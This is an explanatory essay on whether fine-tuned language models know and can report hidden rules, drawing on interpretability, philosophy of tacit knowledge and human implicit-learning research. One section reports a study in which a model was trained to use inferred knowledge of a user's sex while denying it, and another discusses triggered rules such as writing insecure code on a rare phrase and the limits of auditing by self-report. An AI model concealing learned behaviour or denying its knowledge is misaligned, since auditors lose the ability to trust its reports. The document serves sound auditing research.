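# Whether language models know the hidden rules they are fine-tuned to follow

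## Following a rule, representing it and being able to state it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It is first trained on a large amount of text, and its developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning affects a model's tone, what it refuses to do and how well it does narrow tasks. It can also teach the model a conditional rule of the form "if the input has feature C, respond in way R; otherwise respond normally." If all the examples follow the rule, the model can learn it without any example stating it, and can apply it to new inputs.

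Such a model may still be unable to say what the rule is. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, followed simple rules it could not state. Psychologists have long studied the same pattern in people, which they call implicit learning. Asking whether a model "knows" its rule combines three questions: whether its behaviour fits the rule, whether some state inside it represents the rule and causes the behaviour, and whether it can report the rule. Each question needs its own experiment, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

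### A rule in every example and stated in none

A fine-tuning dataset is a list of pairs, each with a context and a target, such as a question and its answer or an article and its summary. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the training objective as raising the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) in the target, given the context and the target tokens before it. Training does this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The objective contains no reference to rules and rewards the right next token however the model arrives at it.

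Suppose a dataset contains a few thousand pairs of messages and replies that follow the rule "if the message contains a digit, end the reply with a question". In one pair, the message is "Suggest a dinner for 4", and the reply describes a lentil soup and ends by asking whether anyone avoids onions. In another, the message is "Suggest a dinner for my parents", and the reply describes the soup and asks nothing. "Suggest a dinner for four" also gets a reply with no closing question, because it contains no digit. No message asks for a closing question, and no reply mentions digits. Training a model on these pairs is hidden-rule fine-tuning. It differs from putting the rule in the prompt, where the model could simply repeat it.

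Real datasets are similar. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built one with 500 rows. In 150 of them, a rare marker came before the prompt and the reply was in French, while the other 350 were ordinary English. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a dataset with about 5% triggered examples and as many near misses, which serve the same purpose as "dinner for four".

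Many of these experiments use a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network takes a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a large table of weights W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin tables, A and B, beside it. The layer's output h then becomes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here r, the rank, is the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α is a constant that scales the addition. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. If W has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, the width of GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers, but with r = 4, A and B together hold only 98,304. Whatever the model learned about digits and closing questions is stored in A and B, so a researcher can remove them to recover the original model and ask it the same questions.

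### Whether the behaviour fits

Suppose the researcher now writes 200 new messages, half of them with a digit. The model ends its reply with a question for 98 of the 100 messages that contain one and for 1 of the 100 that do not. A compliance score m puts both halves into one number:

m = (rate of R when C holds) − (rate of R when C does not) = 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97

The subtraction is needed because a model that ended every reply with a question would score 100% on the messages with digits without following the rule. Its m would be 0. With 100 messages with digits and 100 without, the standard error of m (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 0.02, so this model has clearly learned something very close to the rule.

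It is harder to tell how closely the rule a model follows matches the intended one. A model could follow "contains a digit" or "contains a digit or a Roman numeral" and score the same, unless the test includes an input like "Henry VIII", which has a Roman numeral but no digit. Sherburn and colleagues, who include "contains a digit" among their test rules, give a similar example in which a model that matches "contains the word 'lizard'" perfectly might be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. To address this, they alter the inputs in many ways (misspellings, changes of case, inserted spaces) and require high accuracy on types of alteration that were left out of training. This narrows the set of rules the model might be following, but never to a single rule.

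Suppose a model's learned policy, the mapping from inputs to outputs that training actually produced, is "ask a question when the message mentions any quantity". If the model reports this rule, it describes its own behaviour correctly but not the rule its trainers intended. Sherburn and colleagues count such an answer as correct, provided it describes what the model does on a wide range of inputs.

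### Whether something inside stands for the rule

As a model reads a message, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes the common working assumption that many concepts correspond to directions among these numbers. A direction is a fixed list of the same length, and the more of it an activation contains, the more strongly the concept is present. The survey treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

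A researcher can look for a "contains a digit" direction by averaging the activations over many messages with a digit and subtracting the average over messages without one. If this direction separates new messages well, the activations carry information about digits. This is weak evidence that the model represents the rule, because later layers may not use that information, and the model could presumably tell a digit from a letter before fine-tuning too.

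A causal test goes further. The researcher feeds in a message with no digit and, at some layer, replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + c·v

where c sets the strength. Used in this way v is a steering vector. If the reply to "Suggest a dinner for my parents" now ends with a question, something along v influences the behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept this kind of result as evidence of causal influence and warn against reading it as an explanation, because the added vector may disturb several things at once.

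In the digit case, v may mix "there is a digit here" with "a question is coming", because the fine-tuned model's replies to messages with digits end in a question. Adding v could then produce the question directly and bypass the condition. It would be cleaner to take v from the original model, in which digits and closing questions are unrelated, and add it to the fine-tuned one. Even a success would show only that the state for the condition drives the response. The rule is the link between the two, and that link may exist only as a change in the weights, with no activation that stands for "if a digit, then a question".

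### Whether the model can report it

The simplest test of whether a model can report its rule is articulation, which means stating the rule in its own words without seeing any examples. The researcher asks the model to describe any unusual rule it follows, using 100 differently worded prompts, and it never names the digit rule. The ordinary standard error for 0 out of 100 is zero, even though 100 failures can't prove that the model would never succeed. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) uses the Wilson interval because it is more reliable near 0% and 100%. Here that interval runs from 0 to about 3.7%.

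A model might fail at this because finding the words is hard, so researchers also test recognition. Each prompt offers two statements, the true rule and a decoy such as "I end with a question when the message names a colour", in balanced order. The model picks the true one 55 times out of 100. Guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 picks in 100. The result lies one standard error above chance, and a fair coin lands heads 55 times or more in about 18% of such runs. Nobody should conclude from it that the model recognises its rule. Nor does it show that the model has no inkling, since the 95% interval around 55% stretches from about 45% to 65%. At 1,000 prompts a steady 55% would lie more than three standard errors above chance, if the prompts were different enough to count as separate trials. Even then the original model should face the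 same choice, in case the true rule merely sounds likelier than the decoy.

To state the rule, a model would have to draw on thousands of training pairs, none of which is in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the preceding text. His example is a model answering, without intermediate steps, who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also counts reports on implicitly learned structure as out-of-context reasoning.

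Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes it harder to test whether the model can state a rule it already knows. A model fine-tuned to end its replies with a question, for example, could draft replies to a few imaginary messages, notice the questions, and infer the rule much as an outsider would. It would then state the rule correctly without having known it beforehand, so a tester has to report whether the model could write before answering.

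Agarwal tested all three questions on one real model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The training replies were recipes in which a mechanical search had replaced five ingredients, including garlic and butter, and the prompts never mentioned the ban. The ban always applies, so it is simpler than a conditional rule. After training, the model's own ingredient lists left out all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. Agarwal also trained a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the model's activations, to predict which ingredients a recipe would omit. It reached 83.8% at best, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on each ingredient's overall rate. Agarwal concedes that the probe may have detected the dish rather than the ban, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe lacks soy sauce anyway.

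How accurately the model described its own behaviour depended on the question. When Agarwal asked for the ingredients a traditional chef would use and the model would avoid, it named 0.16 of the five on average, down from 0.48 before training. This score is an odd measure, since the original model scored higher even though it had no ban to report. When asked what it would personally use, the model gave answers that matched its later recipes for 87.8% of ingredients, better than the probe. Had Agarwal asked only for the list, the model would have seemed unaware of its own behaviour, which it can predict fairly well.

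### Not knowing and not saying

A model that fails to name its rule may not know it or may be withholding it, and the two look alike from outside. In either case the model gives some stock reply. Kutsyk and Zieliński observe that fine-tuned models asked about themselves tend to fall back on generic claims to be helpful and harmless.

Researchers have trained a model to conceal something it had learned. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on health and lifestyle questions with answers that suited a user of one sex, and added examples in which the model denied knowing the user's sex. The fine-tuned model gave advice suited to a woman but, when asked, answered that it had no information about the user's gender. No training example stated the user's sex, so the model had to infer it from the answers. It then used this inference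 on new questions where the right choice depended on the user's sex.

The right remedy depends on whether the model knows the rule it follows, because encouraging it to be honest is useless if it doesn't. Kutsyk and Zieliński separate honesty elicitation, which tries to bring out facts a model sometimes reveals but mostly censors, from behavioural self-report, which doesn't assume that the model knows what it does.

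The digit model is more likely to be ignorant of its rule than to be concealing it, since nothing in its fine-tuning rewarded denial, though earlier training may have made it reticent. Two further tests would help. The first is to ask the model to use the rule in another way, such as sorting new messages by whether the reply would end in a question. A model that sorts well but still says it follows no rule has at least some of the knowledge it fails to state. The second is to look for recognition scores far below chance. If the fine-tuned model had picked the true statement in 5 of 100 tries, and the original model in about 50, the fine-tuned model would have to be telling the two statements apart to be wrong so often. A score of 55 is not evidence of this, although a model that concealed its knowledge by answering at random could also get that score.

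### What an auditor gains by asking

Whether a model can state its hidden rules matters in practice for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Fine-tuning can leave a model with a rule nobody wanted, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain rare phrase appears. There are too many possible conditions for a fixed set of test inputs to reliably include the right one. Asking the model takes very little effort by comparison, and Barez and colleagues point out that anyone with an ordinary chat window can do it. Agarwal likewise argues that operators can check constraints without exhaustive testing if the model can report them.

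But an answer is informative only if a model with a hidden rule would answer differently from a model without one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden rule, asks about it, and the model reports none. If models with hidden rules named them 80% of the time, and models without them never invented any, the auditor's estimate should fall to about 2%. If models with hidden rules behave like the digit model, which named its rule in 0 of 100 tries, the estimate should stay at 10%. Barez and colleagues therefore reject self-report as proof that a model has no hidden objective, but recommend it as a source of hypotheses. If a model says that digits make it ask questions, for example, the auditor can easily test this by writing 100 messages with digits and 100 without, and computing m.

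## Philosophical arguments on what compliance proves

The digit model complies with its rule almost perfectly. Philosophers have argued for decades over what this kind of compliance proves, mostly with an eye to people who speak a language well and cannot state its grammar. The argument that compliance does not entail an explicit representation of the rule runs as follows:

1. Compliance is a match between a rule and a system's outputs on the inputs that someone has tried, and nobody can try them all.
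2. Any finite set of inputs and outputs matches more than one rule.
3. Even two systems that give the same output on every possible input can work differently inside.
4. A claim that a system explicitly represents a rule is a claim about its inner workings: some state in it stands for the rule, and the system uses that state.

A system can comply with a rule without representing it explicitly, so compliance does not guarantee an explicit representation. It could still be good evidence of one, as a wet street is good evidence of rain.

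*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a real case in which a model's behaviour matched the wrong rule. A vision model labelled photographs of horses correctly and scored well on tests, but Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that it relied on a watermark that appeared on every horse photograph in the training set. The test photographs came from the same collection, so testing could not reveal the problem.

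### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

*Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (Quine, 1970) gives the classic illustration of how the same behaviour can have different causes. Two schools in Denmark teach English from different systems of grammar that allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys all end up speaking alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, whom neither system guides, much as the law of falling bodies fits a stone without guiding it.

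According to Quine, a rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour accurately, but guides behaviour only if it causes it. For a rule to guide someone, he also required that the person know it and be able to state it. By this standard, the digit rule does not guide the digit model, which never named it, however well the model's replies fit the rule.

Quine was arguing with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, even where a different one would yield the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could favour one grammar over the other, though he did not call Chomsky's view false. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. A linguist could ask native speakers which division is the real one, but Quine thought this was circular because the linguist has no independent account of what "real"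 means here, and so cannot interpret the answer. He thought it more promising to look at which inferences or rewordings speakers accept. King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky did not answer these objections, contrary to what King describes as the general view.

Anyone who questions a fine-tuned model about its rules risks asking a question whose meaning is unclear. "Do you end with a question when the message contains a digit?" is clear, and a tester can check the answer by counting the replies that do. But "Do you follow one rule about digits, or ten rules, one for each digit?" is unclear until the tester has worked out how following one rule would differ from following ten.

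### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned the point about finite evidence into a more radical problem. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and suppose this person has added every one of them correctly. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant another operation, quus:

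x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57; otherwise 5

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 sums, but 68 quus 57 is 5, not 125. The sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the answer that fits what they meant by "plus" before.

One reply is that the person was already disposed to say 125. Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. What someone means by "plus" should settle which answer is correct, not only which answer they would give. Another reply is that the person learned a general method, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. The sceptic then asks the same question about "count". Kripke's own solution was that correctness depends on a community whose members correct one another. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for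 Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, point out that a model under test has no such community, only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments.

The reply about counting shows that the sceptic's doubts also apply to what a model says. If the digit model wrote "I ask a question when the message contains a digit", the sceptic could ask what it meant by "digit". Kripke's argument therefore gives no reason to trust a model's statements over its behaviour, and the same is true for people. The practical lesson for experimenters is that tests below 57 cannot separate plus from quus, so somebody has to test above 57. Inputs chosen to separate rival rules, like those of Sherburn and colleagues, can distinguish between the rules the tester has thought of.

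Some trained networks behave rather like quus. Barman and colleagues trained SmolLM-135M, a small language model, on sums of numbers with up to six digits. It got 94.67% right within that range, 15.85% with seven or eight digits and none with nine or ten. How a network continues past its examples also depends on its design. Qwen3-0.6B, another small model, was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and got no sums right at 23 or 24 digits. With a different way of marking each digit's position, it got 34.2% right.

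Such collapses are ordinary evidence that these models had not learned addition in general. Barman and colleagues treat them as a prediction of the plus/quus problem, which overstates the connection, because Kripke's sceptic would raise the same doubt about a model that added correctly at every length anyone tried.

### What "explicit" can mean

Whether a compliant system represents its rule explicitly also depends on what "explicit" means. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how from knowing that. Someone may know how to make good jokes without having a recipe for them. Ryle argued that skill cannot always consist in consulting a rule, because a person can consult a rule well or badly, so doing it well would require a further rule, and so on without end. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), reject the distinction. They hold that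 knowing how to do something is knowing, of a particular way, that it is a way to do it, but they do not require the person to be able to describe that way in words.

Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) applies to machines more directly. On his account, information is explicit if the system contains something like a written formula that expresses it, and can read that formula. It is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, and tacit if it is only built into the way the system works. A pocket calculator can return 5 for 2 + 3 without storing a formula such as "2 + 3 = 5". Dennett had earlier described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should bring its queen out early. The complaint was fair, although nothing in the program stated such a policy. The digit rule could exist in the model's weights in the same way.

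In *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), David Kirsh cared less about the form of information than about how readily a system can use it. For example, the numeral 391 makes its last digit explicit in this sense, but not its factors, 17 and 23, which take work to find.

Barman and colleagues measured something close to Kirsh's notion in Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning it on addition. They used a linear probe, which does very little computation, to look for the last digit of a sum in the model's activations. For numbers below 1,000, the probe found the digit 12.7% of the time, where chance is 10%. Extra training objectives about numbers raised this to 84.8%. The retrained model got 97.69% of sums right within its training range of 15 digits, but only 0.1% at 18 or 19 digits. Having the information in a usable form was not enough for the model to apply the rule to longer numbers,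 though Barman and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have had trouble representing those numbers.

Stephen Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) distinguishes beliefs from the states that merely help to produce them, which it calls subdoxastic. People cannot consciously access their subdoxastic states, and these states do not combine freely with their beliefs in reasoning. Suppose a speaker's language faculty uses some rule r, and the speaker comes to believe that if r is a rule of English, Chomsky is wrong. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is wrong, because the stored rule does not combine with that belief. A tester could try this on the digit model by telling it that every assistant that asks questions after digits was built in Oslo, then asking the model where it was built. If the model answers "Oslo", but does not do so when the tester names a different habit,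 that would suggest it can use its rule in reasoning.

The psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner treat explicitness as a matter of degree in *A Theory of Implicit and Explicit Knowledge* (1999). They divide knowledge into a content, an attitude towards it (knowing it, as opposed to guessing or wishing it) and a self who has the attitude. A system can represent the content and leave the attitude and the self implicit. The digit model might represent that questions follow digits without representing that this is known, or that it is the one who knows it. It could then continue a story about an assistant with this habit well, and still deny having the habit.

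Drayson's *The psychology of implicit knowledge* gives a more demanding definition, in which people know something explicitly if they can introspect it and state it. Nobody can check directly whether a language model introspects. But a model that passed the tests of articulation, recognition and use in other tasks would have explicit knowledge in a practical sense, whatever the format in which it stores the information.

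### One state behind every instance

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies defended a notion of tacit knowledge that requires more than fitting a rule but less than being able to state it. On their account, a single inner state must cause all the behaviour that the rule covers. Dennett's use of "tacit" does not require this.

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One theory of a speaker lists 100 meanings, one per sentence. Another lists 20, one per word, and adds a principle for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, which raises Quine's question of which one describes the speaker. Evans answered that they predict different patterns of learning and loss. If one state underlies every use of a name, someone who learns the name from a few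 sentences will understand it in the rest, and damage to that state will remove their understanding of all ten sentences that contain it. If each sentence has its own state, damage can remove understanding of any single sentence without affecting the others.

The case for tacit knowledge is strong because models can handle endless new messages. A model cannot have stored a reply to each one, so something inside it must be general. Even Quine thought it trivial that speakers have not learned every sentence separately. If the general thing is a single state, the rule explains the model's behaviour and predicts what will happen when the state changes, which a summary of past outputs cannot do. Refusing to call this knowledge because the model cannot describe it would make knowledge depend on the separate skill of talking about oneself. Most native English speakers cannot describe most of the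 grammar they use, so by that standard they would not know it either.

An experiment on the digit rule could test for such a state. Suppose model A has a single state for "contains a digit", while model B has ten detectors, one for each digit, and each triggers the closing question separately. Both comply perfectly, so testing their replies alone can't distinguish them. The researcher writes 100 messages, ten for each digit, with only one digit in each message. Disabling the single state in A removes the closing question from all 100 replies. Disabling the detector for 4 in B removes it only from the ten replies to messages containing a 4.

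The researcher also needs a control. Even in B, all ten detectors feed into whatever makes the model write a question, so disabling that would affect all 100 replies too. The control is to check whether the model still asks questions for other reasons, such as when a message is too vague to answer. If it does, the disabled state has to do with digits and not with questions in general. The test can also miss a real common cause, because networks often do the same job in several layers, and another layer may take over when one is disabled.

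A steering vector is one possible common cause of this kind, but finding one would not show whether the model could report its rule.

### Tacit knowledge in language models

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge: the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, a single causal factor must account for all the cases that share a pattern, and those cases must share some property that triggers the factor. He thought typical neural networks failed the last condition. A network's activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so no single property marks every mention of coffee.

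Budding replies that the condition is too strict for language models. These models represent words with similar meanings by lists of numbers that lie close together, and she argues that this closeness can replace the identical property that Davies required. Her evidence that such models also have common causal factors comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng and colleagues (2022). They searched a model for the layers that mattered most to a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, then changed the weights there so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model's answers to reworded prompts also changed, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge of facts.

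There are reasons to doubt the evidence, several of which Budding raises herself. The edits did not always carry over to rewordings, and some affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other layers worked about as well as edits in the layers where the search had located the fact. So a successful edit proves that researchers can control the output from a certain place, but not that the model had stored the fact there. The evidence is weaker still for a conditional rule, because every rewording of the Eiffel Tower fact concerns the same tower, whereas "dinner for 4" and "founded in 1987" share only the rule's condition.

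Whether to call such a state knowledge is a separate dispute. Budding notes that a speaker can tacitly know a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to specify it. She adds that the speaker can use this knowledge only in narrow circumstances, while beliefs serve many purposes. She leaves the question open, and in an interview with Cursor, *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, she concedes that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

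In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject Yildirim and Paul's claim that language models have "instrumental knowledge", objecting that it treats models as agents. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues instead that everyday practice gives some reason to ascribe knowledge and beliefs to language models, provided that these words carry no heavy metaphysical commitments, though further evidence could defeat that reason. The common-cause test cannot settle this disagreement, because Goddu and colleagues could accept all its results and still decline to call the state knowledge.

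### A rule stated and not followed

A system can also be given an explicit rule and fail to follow it. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt contained only the task, and another also told the model to assume the answer is yes, read the numbers from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. The procedure helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still fell sharply as the sequences grew longer.

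The paper gives no accuracy figures for that result, but it does for a similar test on addition. The prompt gave the full procedure: add the last digit of each number and the carry, write down the resulting digit, drop the last digits and repeat. The model had to record every step and then give the sum. On 100 problems at each length, Llama's accuracy fell from 82% with five-digit numbers to 0% with 35-digit numbers. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, fell from 90% to 39%.

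Occasional slips would account for part of this. If a model had the same small chance of error at every digit and got 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get about 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen got 39%, which is not far below that. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, so a steady error rate cannot explain why it got none right.

Qwen recorded the steps of the procedure correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero at every step, which would have led to 100,000, but then gave the right answer, 96,460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its own recorded steps. Qwen was given the rule and often produced the sum the rule requires, but apparently by another method. In Quine's terms, its answers fitted the procedure but were not guided by it. Being able to state a rule may be necessary for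 being guided by it, as Quine thought, but it is not sufficient.

### What each position would count as evidence

The positions call for different experiments on the digit model.

| Position | What would show that the model knows its rule |
|---|---|
| Ryle, knowing how | It applies the rule reliably to new kinds of message. |
| Quine, guidance | It can state the rule, and the rule it states helps to cause its replies. |
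| Kripke's sceptic | No fact about its replies, its weights or its statements would be enough. |
| Gareth Evans and Davies, tacit knowledge | Disabling one state removes the closing question for all ten digits and spares other questions. |
| Dennett, explicit representation | It contains a formula-like structure for the rule, and it reads that structure when it replies. |
| Kirsh, explicit representation | It can use the rule at once, with little further computation. |
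| Stich, belief | It combines the rule with new information and draws the right conclusion. |
| Dienes and Perner, full explicitness | It represents the rule as something that it, itself, knows. |

Suppose the researcher found that one state caused all the closing questions, but the model still never named its rule or drew a conclusion from it. Gareth Evans and Davies would credit the model with tacit knowledge, Stich would call the state subdoxastic, and Quine would ask what the word "knowledge" added to the description of the state. They would disagree much less about a model that also named the rule without seeing any examples and answered "Oslo", provided that disabling the same state stopped it from doing either.

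## Experiments on people who learn rules they cannot state

Since 1967, when Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning", psychologists have studied people who follow rules they cannot state. Reber's participants, like a fine-tuned model, saw only examples that obeyed a set of rules. They then applied the rules to new examples but could not say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously. Critics replied that people in such experiments learn something simpler than the rules, and can often report it if asked the right question.

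### Artificial grammars

Reber's examples were strings of letters from an artificial grammar, which is a set of places with permitted moves between them. Each move adds one letter to the string. In the grammar below, which is much simpler than his, every string runs from Start to End.

| From | Add | Move to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M | A |
| Start | V | B |
| A | T or P | A |
| A | X | End |
| B | T or P | B |
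| B | R | End |

The string MTPX is legal because M leads from Start to A, T and P each lead from A back to A, and X leads from A to End. MTPR is illegal because the string is still at A after MTP, and R is allowed only from B. A legal string starts with M or V, continues with zero or more Ts and Ps in any order, and ends in X if it started with M and in R if it started with V.

Reber asked people to memorise strings, such as VXVRXR, from a grammar he had devised. He told them only afterwards that the strings followed rules, then asked them to sort 44 new strings into legal and illegal. According to Shanks and St. John's (1994) critical review of the field, *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, people sorted 79% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, but could not report the rules.

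In a later experiment, Reber and Allen (1978) asked people to justify their decisions as they made them. People gave reasons for 821 of 2,000 decisions, most often that a pair of letters was or wasn't allowed. The other 1,179 may have been guesses or may have drawn on knowledge people could not put into words.

### The sugar factory

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) gave people a simulated sugar factory to run. On each turn the participant chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory made, and tried to bring output to a target of 9,000 tons. With workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, the factory followed the equation

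output = 2 × workers − previous output + r

where r was −1, 0 or 1 at random. The previous output makes this hard to control. Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the participant hires 900 workers. Leaving r aside, output jumps to 12,000 tons, and if the participant keeps the 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000.

People hit the target more often in their second block of 30 turns than in their first, but they answered questions about how the system worked no better after two blocks than after one. In another experiment, Berry and Broadbent explained the relation between input and output to some participants between blocks. Those participants then answered the questions better than the others but did not control the system any better. Berry and Broadbent also used a task with the same structure in which participants tried to make a simulated person friendly.

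These results are more striking together. If the questions had only crudely measured the knowledge people used to run the factory, an explanation that improved their answers should also have helped them run it better.

### Reaction times

In the serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987, a stimulus appears in one of four positions on a screen and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. Nobody tells the participants that the positions follow a sequence. Daniel Willingham and colleagues (1989) used the sequence DBCACBDCBA, in which each letter stands for a position, and showed it 40 times in a row. Even participants who said afterwards that they had noticed no sequence sped up more than people who saw random positions.

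### Knowing the pairs and not the rule

Don Dulany, Richard Carlson and Gary Dewey (1984) doubted that people in grammar experiments were as ignorant of the rules as they seemed. They asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it legal or illegal. Each mark implies a small rule, such as "strings that begin with MT are legal", and researchers can calculate how often that rule is right. These small rules accounted for the participants' accuracy, so Dulany and his colleagues saw no need to assume hidden knowledge.

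Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, explained people's performance by their knowledge of letter pairs. They trained people on whole strings, then showed them single pairs. Only 3 of the 25 pairs from the training strings seemed less familiar than any new pair. On a scale where zero means random answers, people scored 22 on illegal strings containing a pair that the grammar never produces, compared with 7 on strings that had only legal pairs but in an illegal order. A model that used only pair frequency did as well as people, except that people were also sensitive to how strings began and ended.

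A person could do well on a test of the small grammar above by knowing only its letter pairs. The grammar produces 14 different pairs, including MT, TP and PR. Suppose a participant called Ana remembers all 14 and nothing else, and accepts a string if she knows every pair in it. Her test has 20 legal strings and 20 illegal ones. Of the illegal strings, 12 contain an unfamiliar pair, like TV in MTVX, and 8 contain only familiar pairs but end in the wrong letter, like MTPR. Ana accepts the 20 legal strings, rejects the 12 illegal ones with an unfamiliar pair and wrongly accepts the other 8. She gets 32 out of 40 right, or 80%, about what Reber's participants scored.

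If an experimenter now asks Ana for the rule, she cannot say that the last letter depends on the first, because she never learned that. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that she knows the rule unconsciously. She could list the pairs that explain all 40 of her decisions. Her errors show that she wasn't following the rule, because someone who was would reject MTPR as readily as MTVX.

Real participants make similar errors. Servan-Schreiber and Anderson (1990) found that people wrongly accepted 50% of strings that put familiar chunks in an illegal order, but only 26% of strings that broke up the chunks. The gaps between chunks in their training strings may have encouraged people to learn the chunks, though Perruchet and Pacteau got a similar result without gaps. Researchers now build this comparison into their tests. *Procedural or declarative deficit in adults with developmental dyslexia*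 (2026), for example, describes a grammar test with illegal strings made of common pairs, which people should tend to accept if they rely on pairs.

Reber and Lewis (1977) offered evidence that people learn more than pairs of letters. They trained people on some of a grammar's strings and had them unscramble the rest. The pairs in people's answers matched the grammar as a whole better than they matched the training strings. But the correct answers were the strings left out of training, so they had to contain the pairs that were rare in training. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, trained people on single pairs, from which nobody could learn the grammar, and found the same pattern.

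### Asking for the right information

Shanks and St. John turned such criticisms into two requirements for any claim that someone has learned unconsciously. Their information requirement is that the test of awareness must cover the information actually responsible for performance, which the question put to Ana does not do.

In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to say any words they liked, and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to say more plurals but could not say what prompted the murmur. Dulany (1961) showed that they were following their own theory, that they should keep naming things in the same category. This led to more plurals because someone who heard "umhmm" after "emeralds" might go on to "rubies", which is also plural. These people knew what policy they were following, though it was not the experimenter's rule, so the experiment does not show that they were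 following a rule they could not state.

The same problem affects reaction-time experiments. In Willingham's sequence, positions B and C each come up three times in ten and A and D twice, so people can get faster just by learning which positions are common. Shanks and colleagues (1994) added a group that saw the positions in random order but with the same frequencies. People who saw the real sequence but could not report it did not speed up significantly more than this group, so they may have had no knowledge of the sequence to report.

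Lewicki and colleagues (1987) used a more complicated rule, in which the target's position on every seventh trial depended on its positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6. After thousands of trials people had become faster, but none could even say which earlier trials mattered. Yet trial 6 alone was a useful clue, because a target in quadrant A on that trial was twice as likely to appear in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. Someone who had noticed only this could respond faster, and Lewicki and colleagues would still have classed them as unaware.

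Shanks and St. John explain the sugar factory results in a similar way. People may learn what to do in particular situations, such as hiring about 700 workers after an output of 6,000 tons. Practice would then improve their control of the factory without helping them answer general questions about it, while an explanation of the equation would help them answer the questions without improving their control. Both kinds of knowledge could be conscious. Their account is possible but has not been demonstrated, because Berry and Broadbent did not ask people what they would do in each situation.

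### Asking with enough sensitivity

The sensitivity requirement says that a test of awareness must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does. An open question such as "What were the rules?" rarely meets this requirement, because people must search their memory without the letters or lights that prompted them during the task. Nelson (1978) found that recognition tests detect memories that free recall misses, but not the reverse.

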